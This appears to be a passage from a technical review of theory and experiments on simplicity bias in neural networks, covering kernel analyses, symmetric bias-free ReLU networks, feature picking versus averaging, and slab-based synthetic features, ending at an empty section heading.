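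A further difficulty is that predictivity and scale enter the theory only through their product, a_iμ_i. Hermann and colleagues treat μ_i as a measure of predictivity, which is right when the latent's noise has a standard deviation of 1. But as the noise shrinks to zero, both features become perfectly predictive whatever their means, and μ_i becomes another scale factor. The result then doesn't show how predictivity trades off against scale, so their objection to *Gradient Starvation* applies to their own theory too.

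### The kernel in the formula

Hermann and colleagues present their account as one based on neural tangent kernels. The NTK of a two-layer network has two parts, one for each layer of weights that training changes. With random Gaussian weights, changes in the output weights contribute a term proportional to |x|·|x′|·h(u), which is the formula they use. It is known as the arc-cosine kernel of degree one. Changes in the hidden units' weights contribute a second term, and the sum is proportional to

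|x|·|x′|·(h(u) + u·(π − arccos u)/π)

The printed formula is therefore the kernel of a network that trains only its output layer.

The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative only because the kernel uses a quadratic fit to h. For any kernel that depends in this way on the lengths of its inputs and the angle between them, the alignment γ on two opposite points equals 1/√(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the kernel's angular function at −cos θ divided by its value at cos θ. With the exact h, 1 − γ is about θ⁶/(18π²) for small θ, and the sensitivities first differ at the seventh derivative. With the full NTK, 1 − γ is about θ²/(8π²), again for small θ, and the third derivative at b₁ = b₂ = 1 doesn't exist. In all three cases the alignment depends only on θ, so doubling one feature is equivalent to halving the other.

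Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations numerically by running kernel regression on 50 training samples from two Gaussian classes. Both the quadratic kernel and their exact ReLU kernel gave the same pattern of signs as the theorem. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, while the means were 1 for one feature and either 10 or 0.1 for the other, so even the weaker feature's mean was at least ten standard deviations from zero. The check supports the formula close to the noiseless limit, but the networks were trained on data with a mean about 1.28 standard deviations from zero.

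### Labels of −1 and +1

The recipe for the synthetic vectors defines the labels as −1 and +1. In the two-point theory, these labels eliminate φ_even. Its coefficient is the average of label times φ_even over the data, and since φ_even equals 1 at both points, the two labels cancel. The coefficient of φ_odd is 1, so the ReLU network learns

f(x) = φ_odd(x) = (P·x)/|P|²

The linear network learns exactly the same function from the same labels. Only one eigenfunction is left, so the alignment no longer changes with scale, and the ReLU network counts as unbiased under the test, as the linear one does. The fourth theorem therefore depends on the labels being 0 and 1.

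Coding the labels as 0 and 1 adds a constant of ½ to an otherwise odd target function. A trainable constant at the network's output could supply this ½. A two-layer network without bias terms has to build it from even functions such as φ_even, which are zero at the origin and grow in proportion to the input's length. Their sum equals ½ at the training points but not elsewhere, which bends the boundary where the network's output equals ½. The bend comes from the missing constant, not from any difference between the two features.

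The agreement with the linear network doesn't require noiseless data or a quadratic approximation. It follows from writing the activation function as

max(0, u) = ½u + ½|u|

The first term is odd and linear, and the second is even. Averaging over random hidden weights that are as likely to be w as −w cancels the products of an odd and an even term. The kernel is then a multiple of the dot product x·x′ plus a part that doesn't change when x changes sign.

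Suppose the training data are symmetric, meaning that for every example (x, y) there is an equally frequent example (−x, −y). A kernel method that starts at zero output changes its output at x by the average of k(x, x′) over the training inputs x′, each weighted by its current error. As long as the learned function is odd, the errors on x′ and −x′ are equal and opposite. The even part of the kernel then cancels within each pair, leaving only the linear part, so the function stays linear throughout training.

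The argument holds for squared loss and cross-entropy, for any amount of noise and any correlation between the latents, and for the full NTK as well as the printed kernel. The distribution that generates the synthetic vectors has exactly this symmetry, since the negative class is the mirror image of the positive one. So in the limit of infinite data and width, a linear network also shows, at some point in its training, any preference that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms shows in the kernel regime.

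If the two networks start from the same random weights, the linear part of the ReLU kernel is one quarter of the linear network's kernel, because each factor of ½u contributes ½, so the ReLU network follows the same path four times more slowly. The difference in speed matters a great deal with squared loss on overlapping classes, because a linear model then relies mostly on the larger feature early in training and weighs the two equally only at the end.

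An example with a scale ratio of 4, two features of predictivity 0.9 and independent noise shows the size of the effect. If training stops when the linear network's latent weights have fallen to a ratio of 2 to 1, the ReLU network's weights are still at 5.8 to 1. On the probe grid, the linear network would have a reliance of 0.5 and the ReLU network a reliance of 0.83. An experimenter who gave both networks the same number of steps would find that the ReLU network was more biased, even though it computed a linear function throughout. (These figures come from solving the linear model's training equation, not from an experiment.)

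### The same result for hidden units that learn

The kernel argument assumes that the hidden units' weights barely change during training. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, reach a similar result for the feature-learning regime. They first use the same split of the activation function to show that any two-layer ReLU network without bias terms computes a linear function plus an even one, so the only odd functions it can represent are linear. This holds for any weights, so it doesn't depend on how the network is trained. It also holds for leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero.

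Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which a ReLU network learns the same linear function as a linear network and follows the same path to it during training. Every input x must occur in the data as often as −x, and the target must be odd, so that y(−x) = −y(x). The network has two layers and no bias terms, and is trained by gradient flow on the whole dataset with squared or logistic loss.

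They also assume that all hidden units' initial input weights lie along one direction, with each unit's input weights proportional to its output weight. The positive and negative output weights must also have the same total squared size. Ordinary random weights don't satisfy these conditions, but Zhang and colleagues prove that on symmetric data a network with very small initial weights approaches such an alignment early in training. The balance between positive and negative weights becomes exact as the width goes to infinity.

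Under these conditions, the ReLU network at time t computes exactly the same function as a linear network at time t/2, provided the ReLU network's initial weights are √2 times as large. For leaky units, the factor ½ becomes (1 + α)/2. Because the two networks follow the same path, they converge to the same solution, which is the least-squares solution for squared loss and the maximum-margin solution for logistic loss on linearly separable data.

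The proof works because each hidden unit is active on only one side of a plane through the origin. On symmetric data, the half of the inputs that activates a unit has the same covariance and the same average product of input and label as the full dataset. The unit therefore receives the same information about the task as a linear unit would, but from only half of the inputs.

In simulations with small random Gaussian initial weights that did not meet the alignment assumption, the weights of the ReLU and linear networks differed by less than 0.3% after rescaling. Zhang and colleagues also prove the result with a penalty on the squared weights, and report evidence that parts of it hold for larger initial weights and moderately large learning rates. This evidence is the most relevant to the vector experiments, which used ordinary Glorot weights that are not small in this sense.

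In *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, Hajjar and Chizat (2022) study infinitely wide networks trained on the full data distribution instead of a sample. They show that when the target function is odd, the output of a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms follows the dynamics of a linear predictor and can be guaranteed to converge exponentially fast.

The classes in the synthetic vectors overlap, so the labels aren't strictly a function of the input. But with squared loss, only the average label at each input affects the expected gradient, and for two mirrored Gaussian classes this average is an odd function. The conditions on the data therefore hold for the distribution as a whole, though not for a random sample of 3,200 examples.

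### Remaining explanations for the measured bias

The trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer were more biased than linear ones, so the experiments must differ in some way from the symmetric case or from its final stage. The table lists the possible differences and whether Hermann and colleagues varied each one on the vector data.

| Candidate | How it could separate the two networks | Varied in the vector experiments |
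|---|---|---|
| Bias terms | Odd functions no longer have to be linear | No |
| More layers | Deep networks can compute odd nonlinear functions | Yes, and bias grew with depth |
| Finite sample | Random examples are not exactly symmetric | No |
| Unfinished training | The ReLU network is at an earlier stage | No |
| Labels of 0 and 1 | The target has an even part | No |
| Finite width | The initial function is random and partly nonlinear | Yes, but with no stated conclusion |

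The paper specifies that the random networks used for nesting have no bias weights, but not whether the trained networks had any. Biases break the symmetry because changing the sign of the input no longer changes the sign of the sum that a hidden unit receives. If the biases start at zero and the output weights have variance 1, training the biases adds a term to the kernel whose odd part, arcsin(u)/(2π), is not linear in the input. This odd part is never larger than ¼, whereas the linear term grows with the inputs' lengths, so the odd part should matter little for learning a strongly amplified feature. It could matter more for the small feature, but calculating the kernel isn't enough to tell how it would change the network's reliance.

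*Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the effect of bias terms experimentally in the feature-learning regime. It reports that adding them makes the dynamics of ReLU networks more like those of linear models, though on nonlinear problems the resemblance appears early in training and is temporary. Bias terms also strengthened the networks' preference for simple features. The experiments didn't compare two equally simple features of different scales, so they don't establish whether bias terms cause the preference for the larger one. They do make it less likely that bias terms alone would cause linear and ReLU networks to behave differently early in training.

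Depth clearly contributes something in the vector experiments. Zhang and colleagues give an example of an odd nonlinear function that three layers can compute without bias terms:

g(x) = σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂)) − σ(σ(−x₁) − σ(−x₂))

The function g equals 1 at (2, 1) and 2 at (2, −1). A linear function with those values would equal 3 at the sum of the two points, (4, 0), but g equals 4 there, so g is not linear. In practice, deep networks may not learn such nonlinear functions. Zhang and colleagues trained deep ReLU networks with symmetric inputs, a linear target and small initial weights, and the networks formed weights of very low rank and computed a linear function. Even if deep networks do learn nonlinear functions like g, depth can't explain the bias of networks with one hidden layer.

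A finite sample could matter if a network bent its boundary around individual exceptions, but this is hard without bias terms. Multiplying the input by a positive number then multiplies the output by the same number, whatever the network's depth, so all inputs in the same direction from the origin receive the same class. The synthetic vectors also lie in a plane, since they contain only the two latents. To fit one exception, the network would have to assign a whole wedge of the plane, including every other training example in it, to the exception's class. With 3,200 examples, that would usually increase the error. Memorizing exceptions is therefore a more plausible cause in networks that have bias terms, or in data with many noise coordinates, like those of Puli and colleagues.

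Unfinished training is the explanation that needs the fewest extra assumptions. It predicts more bias in ReLU networks than in linear ones after the same number of updates, without requiring the ReLU network to compute anything nonlinear. It also fits the increase in bias with depth, since Glorot weights weaken the signal at every layer of a ReLU network. It doesn't obviously explain the similar bias of tanh networks. A tanh unit is an odd nonlinear function, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply to it.

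One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. It would add the mirror image (−x, −y) of every training example to the synthetic data, train a wide two-layer ReLU network without bias terms on labels of −1 and +1, and compare it with a linear network at the same training loss rather than after the same number of steps. The theory predicts that any difference in reliance between the two networks would disappear as the width grows. Restoring the bias terms, the random sample and the additional layers one at a time would then show which of them brings the difference back.

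## Theory of trained ReLU networks when features are equally easy

A linear model trained from zero gives equal weight to two features that are equally predictive and have the same scale. When a network's hidden units can align with particular features, the outcome depends on the setting. Proofs show that in some settings the network may learn one feature by chance and ignore the other, while in others each hidden unit may learn an average of all the features of a class. The shape of the activation function near zero accounts for much of this difference.

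### Two sufficient features per class

People can recognize a car in a photograph by its headlights, its wheels or its windows, and most photographs show all of these. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) call such data multi-view. Their simplest case has two classes with two features each. Of the examples in a class, 80% contain both of its features, 10% contain only the first and 10% only the second. Every example also contains a trace of one feature of the other class, much as a headlight may look a little like a cat's eye.

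A network that learns only one feature per class can classify 90% of the examples. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent learns only one feature for nearly every class, then memorizes the remaining training examples by their noise. It classifies every training example correctly but misclassifies about half of the test examples that contain a single feature. If these make up a share μ of the data, the test error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. The random initial weights determine which feature the network learns.

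### How a small head start grows

The network in this theorem processes each input in patches, and the two features of a class appear in different patches. Each hidden unit applies its weights to every patch and adds up the results. Its activation function is a smoothed ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, z^q/(qτ^(q−1)) for inputs between zero and a small threshold τ, and linear above τ. Allen-Zhu and Li mostly use q = 4, but their proof covers constant powers q ≥ 3.

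A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the power q affects the outcome. Let u₁ and u₂ be the dot products of a unit's weights with the two features. Early in training, the loss has about the same slope on every example, so below the threshold each dot product grows according to

du_i/dt = C · u_i^(q−1)

where C is the same for both features. Suppose the unit starts with u₁ = 0.011 and u₂ = 0.010, a head start of 10%, and the threshold is 1.

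| Power q | u₂ when u₁ reaches 1 | Ratio of u₁ to u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain ReLU) | 0.999 | 1.001 : 1 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 1.1 : 1 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 10 : 1 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 42 : 1 |

With a plain ReLU, both dot products grow at the same constant rate, so the head start becomes negligible. With a ReLU raised to the power q = 2, the ratio between them stays the same, and with higher powers it increases. At q = 4, the unit raises both dot products to the fourth power, so the second feature ends up contributing about three million times less to the unit's output than the first.

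Once the first feature produces a large margin, gradient starvation limits how much the network learns the second. When the features are equally easy, random initialization, rather than feature strength, determines which one the network learns first.

The size of the initial weights also matters. If both dot products start ten times larger in the example above, the final ratio at q = 4 is only about 4 to 1. If they start above the threshold, where the activation is linear, the ratio shrinks. The theorem uses Gaussian initial weights with a variance of 1/k, where k is the number of classes, so for large k the dot products start well below the threshold. In a network with many units, the unit with the largest initial dot product may be different for each feature. The outcome then depends on how the largest initial dot product with the first feature compares to the largest with the second.

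The network could learn the losing feature from examples that contain only that feature, but the theorem's training set has too few of them. With the parameters in the main text, each class has about k^0.2 single-feature training examples, or two or three for 100 classes. Allen-Zhu and Li say the result extends to other sample sizes. But with many more single-feature examples, the feature they share might outweigh the noise that distinguishes them, and the network might learn both features. Paren's networks likewise needed more data before they used the better of two parities.

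Chance can matter even when the features aren't exactly equal. The theorem allows one feature of a class to be consistently stronger than the other, and the initial weights can still reverse the order in which the network learns them. So a small difference in availability may only make the network more likely to rely on one feature, while a large difference can determine which one it relies on. This seems to have happened for Scimeca and colleagues, whose networks followed colour from all ten random initializations.

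### What ensembles reveal

If each network learns a random selection of features, several networks together should cover more features than any one of them. Averaging the outputs of an ensemble of independently trained networks improves accuracy in practice. In the theory, a small ensemble reduces the error from about 0.5μ to at most 0.001μ. If each network learned only one of two features, with equal probability, the chance that ten independently trained networks would all miss a given feature would be 1 in 1,024.

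Allen-Zhu and Li compared ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of kernel models, whose features stay fixed during training. They also trained the sum of ten models as one large model, and used distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of a model or ensemble. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Model | Ordinary ResNet-28-2 | Kernel version of ResNet-10-4 |
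|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.4% | 31.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 81.1% | 38.3% |
| Sum of ten, trained as one model | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Single model distilled from the ensemble | 79.0% | 31.4% |
| Single model distilled from another single model | 78.1% | 27.6% |

The single-model figure is the average of ten runs for the ordinary network and the best of ten for the kernel model. Training the sum of the models as one worked better than the ensemble for kernel models but worse for ordinary networks. The theory suggests that ordinary networks did worse because ten networks trained as one share a single error, so once any of them has learned a sufficient feature, the others have little left to learn. When networks are trained separately, what one learns does not reduce the error the others train on.

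Distillation shows that a single ordinary network has enough capacity for most of what the ensemble has learned. According to the theory, distillation works because the ensemble also gives small scores to other classes. An ensemble that has learned every feature of a cat gives a small cat score to a car whose headlights look like cat's eyes. To reproduce that score, the new network has to learn the corresponding cat feature, even though it could classify the training images without it. Distilling one model into another combines two random selections of features, which in the theory roughly halves the error. Ensembling also helped distilled networks less than ordinary ones, raising accuracy from 78.9% to 80.4%, as expected if each distilled network had already learned most of the features.

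The benefit of ensembles seems to require some structure in the data, which suggests that averaging does more than cancel random errors. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests on synthetic Gaussian data, ensembles hardly helped, even though accuracy varied more between runs than it did on CIFAR-100. Allen-Zhu and Li also argue from the stable accuracy of their CIFAR-100 networks, which had standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points between runs. This is weaker evidence, because networks can make the same number of errors on different pictures, and averaging could still cancel those errors.

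Another experiment supports the assumption that photographs contain redundant features. Allen-Zhu and Li took the 32-channel output of an early block of a trained ResNet-28-2 and trained the remaining layers on only four channels at a time. The accuracy of single models fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but an ensemble of eight such models still reached 78.8%, close to the 80.3% of an ensemble with access to all the channels. However, these accuracies don't show which feature a network relied on. A more direct test would be to train networks from many random seeds on images with two matched cues, such as Wolff and Wolff's shapes and discs of equal size, and check whether the preferred cue changes with the seed.

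### Clusters and the average of a class

The results on averaging concern data in which each example has only one of its class's features. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) draw each example from one of k clusters and assign each cluster to one of two classes. One class might consist of cats, dogs and horses, and the other of cars, ships and trucks. The cluster centres are nearly perpendicular and have length √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. A network that ignores a cluster must either misclassify that cluster's examples or memorize them.

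Frei and colleagues ask how robust the trained network is, meaning how large a deliberately chosen change to an input must be to change the network's answer. They start from an earlier theorem about two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow with logistic or exponential loss, rather than following training step by step. According to the theorem, if the training loss becomes low enough, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem over all the network's weights. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for an optimum but isn't necessarily the best solution.

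They prove that every such point classifies new examples well but is fragile if both classes have a constant share of the clusters. A perturbation of length around √(d/k) can change the network's answer on nearly any input. Its direction is the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's, so the same perturbation, with a sign that depends on the input's class, works on nearly all inputs and on every trained network. The result holds for any width and for any initialization from which training reaches a low loss.

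Much more robust networks exist for the same data. Frei and colleagues construct one with a unit for each cluster. The unit for cluster j has weights 4μ_j/d and bias −2, where μ_j is the cluster's centre. Its weighted sum, including the bias, is 2 at that centre and about −2 at the others, so it outputs zero for other clusters. Changing this network's prediction requires a perturbation of length around √d. With 100 clusters, that is roughly ten times the length needed for the trained networks, ignoring constants.

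Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, identify what the individual units learn in a similar setting. They train a two-layer ReLU network by gradient descent on logistic loss, with fixed output weights, perpendicular centres and very small initial weights. They prove that the input weights of every unit with a positive output weight approach

λ · Σ μ_j/|μ_j|²

where the sum runs over the clusters of the positive class and λ is the same for all units. Units with negative output weights do the same for the negative class. All units on the same side therefore end up pointing in nearly the same direction, whatever their initial weights.

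This happens because a plain ReLU has a slope of 1 on every example that activates it, however weakly. While the errors are about equal, all active examples of a class pull a unit equally, and the sum of these pulls points towards the class average. As the unit turns that way, any remaining clusters of the class begin to activate it too. The power of 1 in the growth calculation has the same effect because it makes the growth rate constant, which gives no lasting advantage to the feature that starts ahead.

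Li and colleagues also prove that more detailed labels can prevent the averaging. If the network is trained to predict the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent aligns each unit with a single cluster centre, and combining the cluster scores gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. The labels alone don't guarantee this robustness, because a network whose units mix their own cluster's centre with the sum of all centres in the class can also predict every cluster correctly but is fragile.

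The theorem requires the number of input coordinates to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which would mean around ten billion coordinates for ten clusters, up to an unspecified constant. Li and colleagues still saw the predicted averages in simulations with ten clusters and only 3,072 coordinates. They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 after merging its ten classes into two groups of five and training two new layers on top of a pretrained ResNet-18. The units were about equally aligned with the mean features of all five classes in their group, whereas units trained with the ten original labels were mostly aligned with a single class.

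Li and colleagues also trained full networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, and in both cases the networks trained with ten labels were more robust than those trained with two. This is weaker evidence for averaging, because ten labels also give the network more information about each image.

### Changing the power of the activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, test the role of the activation function by changing its power while keeping the kind of data the same. Each unit in their networks computes

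σ(w·x)^p / |w|^(p−1)

where σ is the ReLU. At p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU unit. For inputs of length 1, it equals the ReLU's output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. A higher power therefore weakens a unit's response to inputs that are only loosely aligned with it.

When the initial weights are very small, the units first change direction and only later grow. Min and Vidal show that in this first phase, a unit with a positive output weight turns towards a weighted sum of the examples that activate it. Each example has weight p·cos^(p−1), where cos is the cosine between the unit and the example, with a minus sign for the negative class. Consider a unit whose cosines with two positive centres are 0.8 and 0.6. At p = 1, the centres have equal weight, so the unit turns towards their average. At p = 2, the weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6,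 which matches the unit's current direction, so it doesn't turn. At p = 3, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, so the unit turns towards the centre that was already closer.

This calculation from their formula gives the same threshold as the growth race, with a power of 2 preserving a head start, lower powers reducing it and higher powers increasing it. Min and Vidal's theorem covers p = 1 and p ≥ 3, but only early in training and only for data exactly at the cluster centres. They conjecture that training ends with class averages at p = 1 and with single clusters at p = 3 or somewhat above. Li and colleagues have since proved the p = 1 part under their own assumptions, including fixed output weights.

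Min and Vidal support the conjecture with simulations of ten clusters, six in one class and four in the other. The dominant units learned the two class averages at p = 1 and all ten centres at p = 3. With K clusters whose centres have length 1, a classifier built from class averages fails at an input perturbation of about 1/√K, or 0.32 for ten clusters. A classifier built from single clusters with p ≥ 2 is more robust, withstanding perturbations up to about 0.71 for any number of clusters.

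Aligning each unit with a single cluster isn't enough for robustness if the units are plain ReLUs without bias terms. Suppose such a network has one unit of equal weight for each of 100 clusters, with 50 clusters in each class. An attacker can move an input slightly towards all 50 centres of the opposite class, and the small responses of their units add up. The network's answer changes at a distance of 1/√51, or about 0.14, which is hardly better than the 0.10 for class averages. (This calculation is not in the paper.) A higher power suppresses these small responses, as do the negative bias terms in Frei and colleagues' construction. The example also shows that a network can be fragile without having learned class averages, so Frei and colleagues' theorem alone doesn't determine what the units have learned.

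Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones in real images, and found that higher powers made the networks more robust. These networks used ordinary initial weights and the Adam optimizer, and their units did not align with individual digits. At higher powers the networks kept more varied hidden features, which Min and Vidal suggest is why robustness improved. The experiment supports using the activation in practice, but it does not support the conjecture about single clusters.

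### What decides between picking and averaging

| Analysis | Features in an example | Power near zero | Initial weights | Output weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Usually both features of the class, in separate patches | 3 or more | Variance 1/k | Fixed | Network learns one feature per class by chance |
| Frei and colleagues | One cluster | 1 | Any that lead to a low loss | Trained | Network is sensitive to all cluster directions |
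| Li and colleagues | One cluster | 1 | Very small | Fixed | Each unit averages its class |
| Min and Vidal | One cluster | 1, or 3 and above | Very small | Trained | Units average at power 1 and, by conjecture, pick single clusters from power 3 |

At least for individual units, the power of the activation determines which way they turn, since Min and Vidal changed the outcome by changing only the power. The loss and the angle between the features can't explain the different outcomes, because all four analyses use cross-entropy or a close relative, and features that are perpendicular or nearly so. Small initial weights give the units time to turn before the loss falls, but don't determine the direction, since they occur with both picking and averaging.

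Whether the whole network drops a feature also depends on the data. In Min and Vidal's simulations at p = 3, each unit learned one cluster, but together the units covered all ten, because every cluster had examples that the network could not classify using another cluster's feature. In the multi-view data, most examples contain both features, so a network can learn one and gain little from learning the other.

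The features must also reach the unit separately. If a fully connected network receives v₁ + v₂ as a single input, every update from that example is a multiple of v₁ + v₂, so the unit's dot products with v₁ and v₂ grow by the same amount whatever the power. The theory that chance determines which feature a unit learns therefore doesn't carry over directly to Hermann and colleagues' synthetic vectors, which add the two features together in one input.

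It is also unclear why ordinary ResNets, which use plain ReLUs, would pick features by chance, as the ensemble experiments suggest. Depth may have an effect similar to a higher power. If each feature passed through its own chain of L equal weights a, its signal would be multiplied by a^L, and each weight would grow at a rate proportional to a^(L−1). This is the equation of the growth race with q = L, so a head start would increase with three or more layers. Real networks share units between features and often normalize their signals, so this calculation only shows that a smoothed activation may not be necessary.

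Picking and averaging can look the same in experiments that report only a mean over random seeds. If half of the networks rely entirely on one feature and half on the other, the mean reliance is zero, as it would be if every network weighed them equally. Hermann and colleagues averaged most of their vector results over ten runs, which is reasonable when a difference in scale pushes all runs the same way. For matched features, the spread between runs is more informative than the mean. It should also be measured separately for each class, because a network in the multi-view theory can learn the first feature of one class and the second feature of another.

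## Theory and tests of a linear feature against a nonlinear one

When two features are equally easy, chance or averaging can determine what a hidden unit learns. Chance matters much less when one feature needs only a linear boundary and the other needs a nonlinear one. The nesting experiments compared such features, but nesting changes several properties at once. Simpler constructions vary only the function that maps a feature to a label. ReLU networks trained on these learn the linear feature first, for a reason that can be calculated. Whether they later learn the nonlinear feature depends largely on how often the two features disagree.

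### Features made of slabs

Shah and colleagues, who also made the collages of digits and photographs, built synthetic features, called blocks, that each occupy one coordinate of the input. In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. In a k-slab block, the two classes alternate across k separate intervals. They measure a feature's complexity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes perfectly using that feature alone, which is one for a linear block and k − 1 for a k-slab block.

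Their theorem concerns an input with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and d − 2 noise coordinates. The linear coordinate is +1 or −1 depending on the class. The slab coordinate is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, so either feature alone determines the label. The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units without bias terms, and training changes only the input weights. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), so an example stops contributing to the gradient once its margin reaches 1.

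After a constant number of steps on very large batches, every hidden unit's weight on the linear coordinate is close to 2/√k in absolute value. Its weight on the slab coordinate is at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d), so this weight has hardly moved from its small initial value. Training ends because the weights on the linear coordinate are just large enough to bring the hinge loss to zero. On a positive example, the half of the units with positive output weights of 1/√k have a combined output of (k/2)·(1/√k)·(2/√k) = 1, the point at which the hinge loss reaches zero.

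The first training step explains the difference. The push on a unit's weight for coordinate i is proportional to the average of y·x_i over the examples that activate the unit, counting the others as zero. For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is always 1, and half of the examples activate a typical unit, so the push is 0.5. For the slab coordinate, the examples at −1 and +1 cancel, unless the unit is active more often on one side than on the other. A random unit has only a slight imbalance of this kind, which produces a push of about 0.2/√d. With 50 coordinates, this is 18 times weaker than the push on the linear coordinate. (The calculation is not in the paper, and assumes that the two outer positions are equally common.)

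Splitting the ReLU into ½u and ½|u| also shows why. The linear term can use the linear feature at once. The slab is an even function of its coordinate, so a linear network couldn't learn it at all. In a ReLU network, only the absolute-value term can use the slab, and that term is useful only once the unit's weights already point roughly towards it. The linear term therefore finds the linear feature sooner.

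### Networks that ignore 49 perfect features

Shah and colleagues used inputs with 50 coordinates in their experiments, rotated at random so that no feature lined up with a single input coordinate. One dataset had a linear block and 49 independent 5-slab blocks, each perfectly predictive. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the linear block. Replacing all 49 slab coordinates of each test example with values from other examples changed neither the networks' classifications nor the distribution of their output scores. Replacing the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance.

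The networks could have learned the slabs, because networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with them after the researchers removed the linear block. Adding more slabs didn't make networks use them either, and a network with 2,000 hidden units ignored 249 of them. The preference also holds between nonlinear features. Networks given one 5-slab block and 49 7-slab blocks relied only on the 5-slab block.

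Such networks are much more fragile than they need to be. An input change of constant length is enough to fool a network that uses one coordinate, while a classifier that averages one good rule for each coordinate would tolerate changes of length proportional to √d. The researchers looked for a single perturbation that would mislead a network on most inputs, and 99.6% of the one they found fell on the linear coordinate.

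Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature less predictive. They moved 10% of the examples into the gap between the classes, at random, so that a linear rule could be at most 95% accurate. They combined this linear block with perfectly predictive 7-slab blocks, then trained six fully connected networks, searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and it fell to about 50% when they randomized the linear coordinate.

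Training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. Since the linear coordinate can predict only about 95% of the labels, the networks must have fitted most of the remaining examples in a way that didn't carry over to new data. The linear model of Puli and colleagues similarly memorized exceptions by their noise.

Ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest feature. Averaging the networks couldn't recover the other features because every network ignored them, unlike in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, where different networks learn different features.

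### Reducing the input to a few directions

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for training that runs to convergence. Within each class, the input coordinates are independent. The first coordinate separates the classes linearly, and its absolute value is always at least γ. No other coordinate separates them linearly, because on each one the negative class includes the value 0 and the positive class includes both −1 and +1, as in a 3-slab. At least one of these other coordinates determines the label by itself.

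The network is infinitely wide, has bias terms, and trains both layers with cross-entropy from an initialization that lets the hidden units turn. If γ is at least 1 and training converges under some technical conditions, the network ends up with only two kinds of hidden unit. Its output is proportional to

σ(γx₁ + 1) − σ(1 − γx₁)

which contains none of the other coordinates, however many there are.

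The proof relies on an earlier result that such networks converge to a maximum-margin classifier. Shah and colleagues describe reliance on the linear feature as reducing the margin, but they define margin differently. Shah's margin is a distance in input space, which grows when a classifier uses more features. Morwani's is the output on the hardest example for a fixed total size of the weights, and a feature that requires several units uses up more of that total.

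This second kind of margin makes it possible to compare complexity with scale. Suppose the first coordinate is exactly γ or −γ and the slab takes the values −1, 0 and +1. A network that uses only the slab can reach a margin of 0.1. One that uses only the linear feature reaches 0.35 at γ = 1, and still reaches 0.22 at γ = ½, where the gap between the classes is the same for both features. The two are level at γ ≈ 0.2, when the slab's gap is about two and a half times as wide. For smaller γ, the maximum-margin network has to use the slab. (These figures are a calculation from the definition of the margin and are not in the paper.)

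The linear feature therefore has an advantage in complexity even when the gaps are equal, but enough scale can cancel it. The assumption that γ is at least 1 gives the linear feature an advantage in scale as well. A second theorem, which covers the kernel regime on a dataset of isolated points, requires γ to be at least 7, so neither theorem separates the effect of complexity from that of scale. Shah and colleagues say their theorem holds even when the linear feature has a much smaller margin than the slab, but it describes the network after a few steps, not at convergence.

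Morwani and colleagues also looked for simplicity bias using photographs. They passed the photographs through a frozen ResNet-50, trained a small ReLU network on its 2,048 outputs, and searched the space of those outputs for a few directions that determined the small network's answers. They tested a set of directions by combining one example's component along them with the rest of another example.

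| Dataset | Training regime | Directions | Accuracy | Accuracy after replacing everything else | Accuracy after replacing those directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | Feature-learning | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | Feature-learning | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | Feature-learning | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Imagenette, two classes | Kernel | 1 | 92.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
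| Imagenette, ten classes | Kernel | 15 | 80.0% | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Waterbirds | Kernel | 6 | 90.5% | 89.7% | 62.4% |

In the feature-learning regime, the directions came from the first layer's weights, whose effective rank dropped sharply by the end of training. In the kernel regime the rank stayed high, so the researchers had to search for the directions by optimization. After they removed these directions, new networks trained on what remained were still accurate, so the first networks had left useful information unused.

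The networks may not have relied on one simple feature. Any linear classifier for two classes depends on a single direction, even if that direction averages a hundred features. The direction found for Imagenette could combine colour, shape and background equally. The second network could still have succeeded in that case, because removing one mixture of redundant features leaves other mixtures intact.

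### A linear shortcut against XOR

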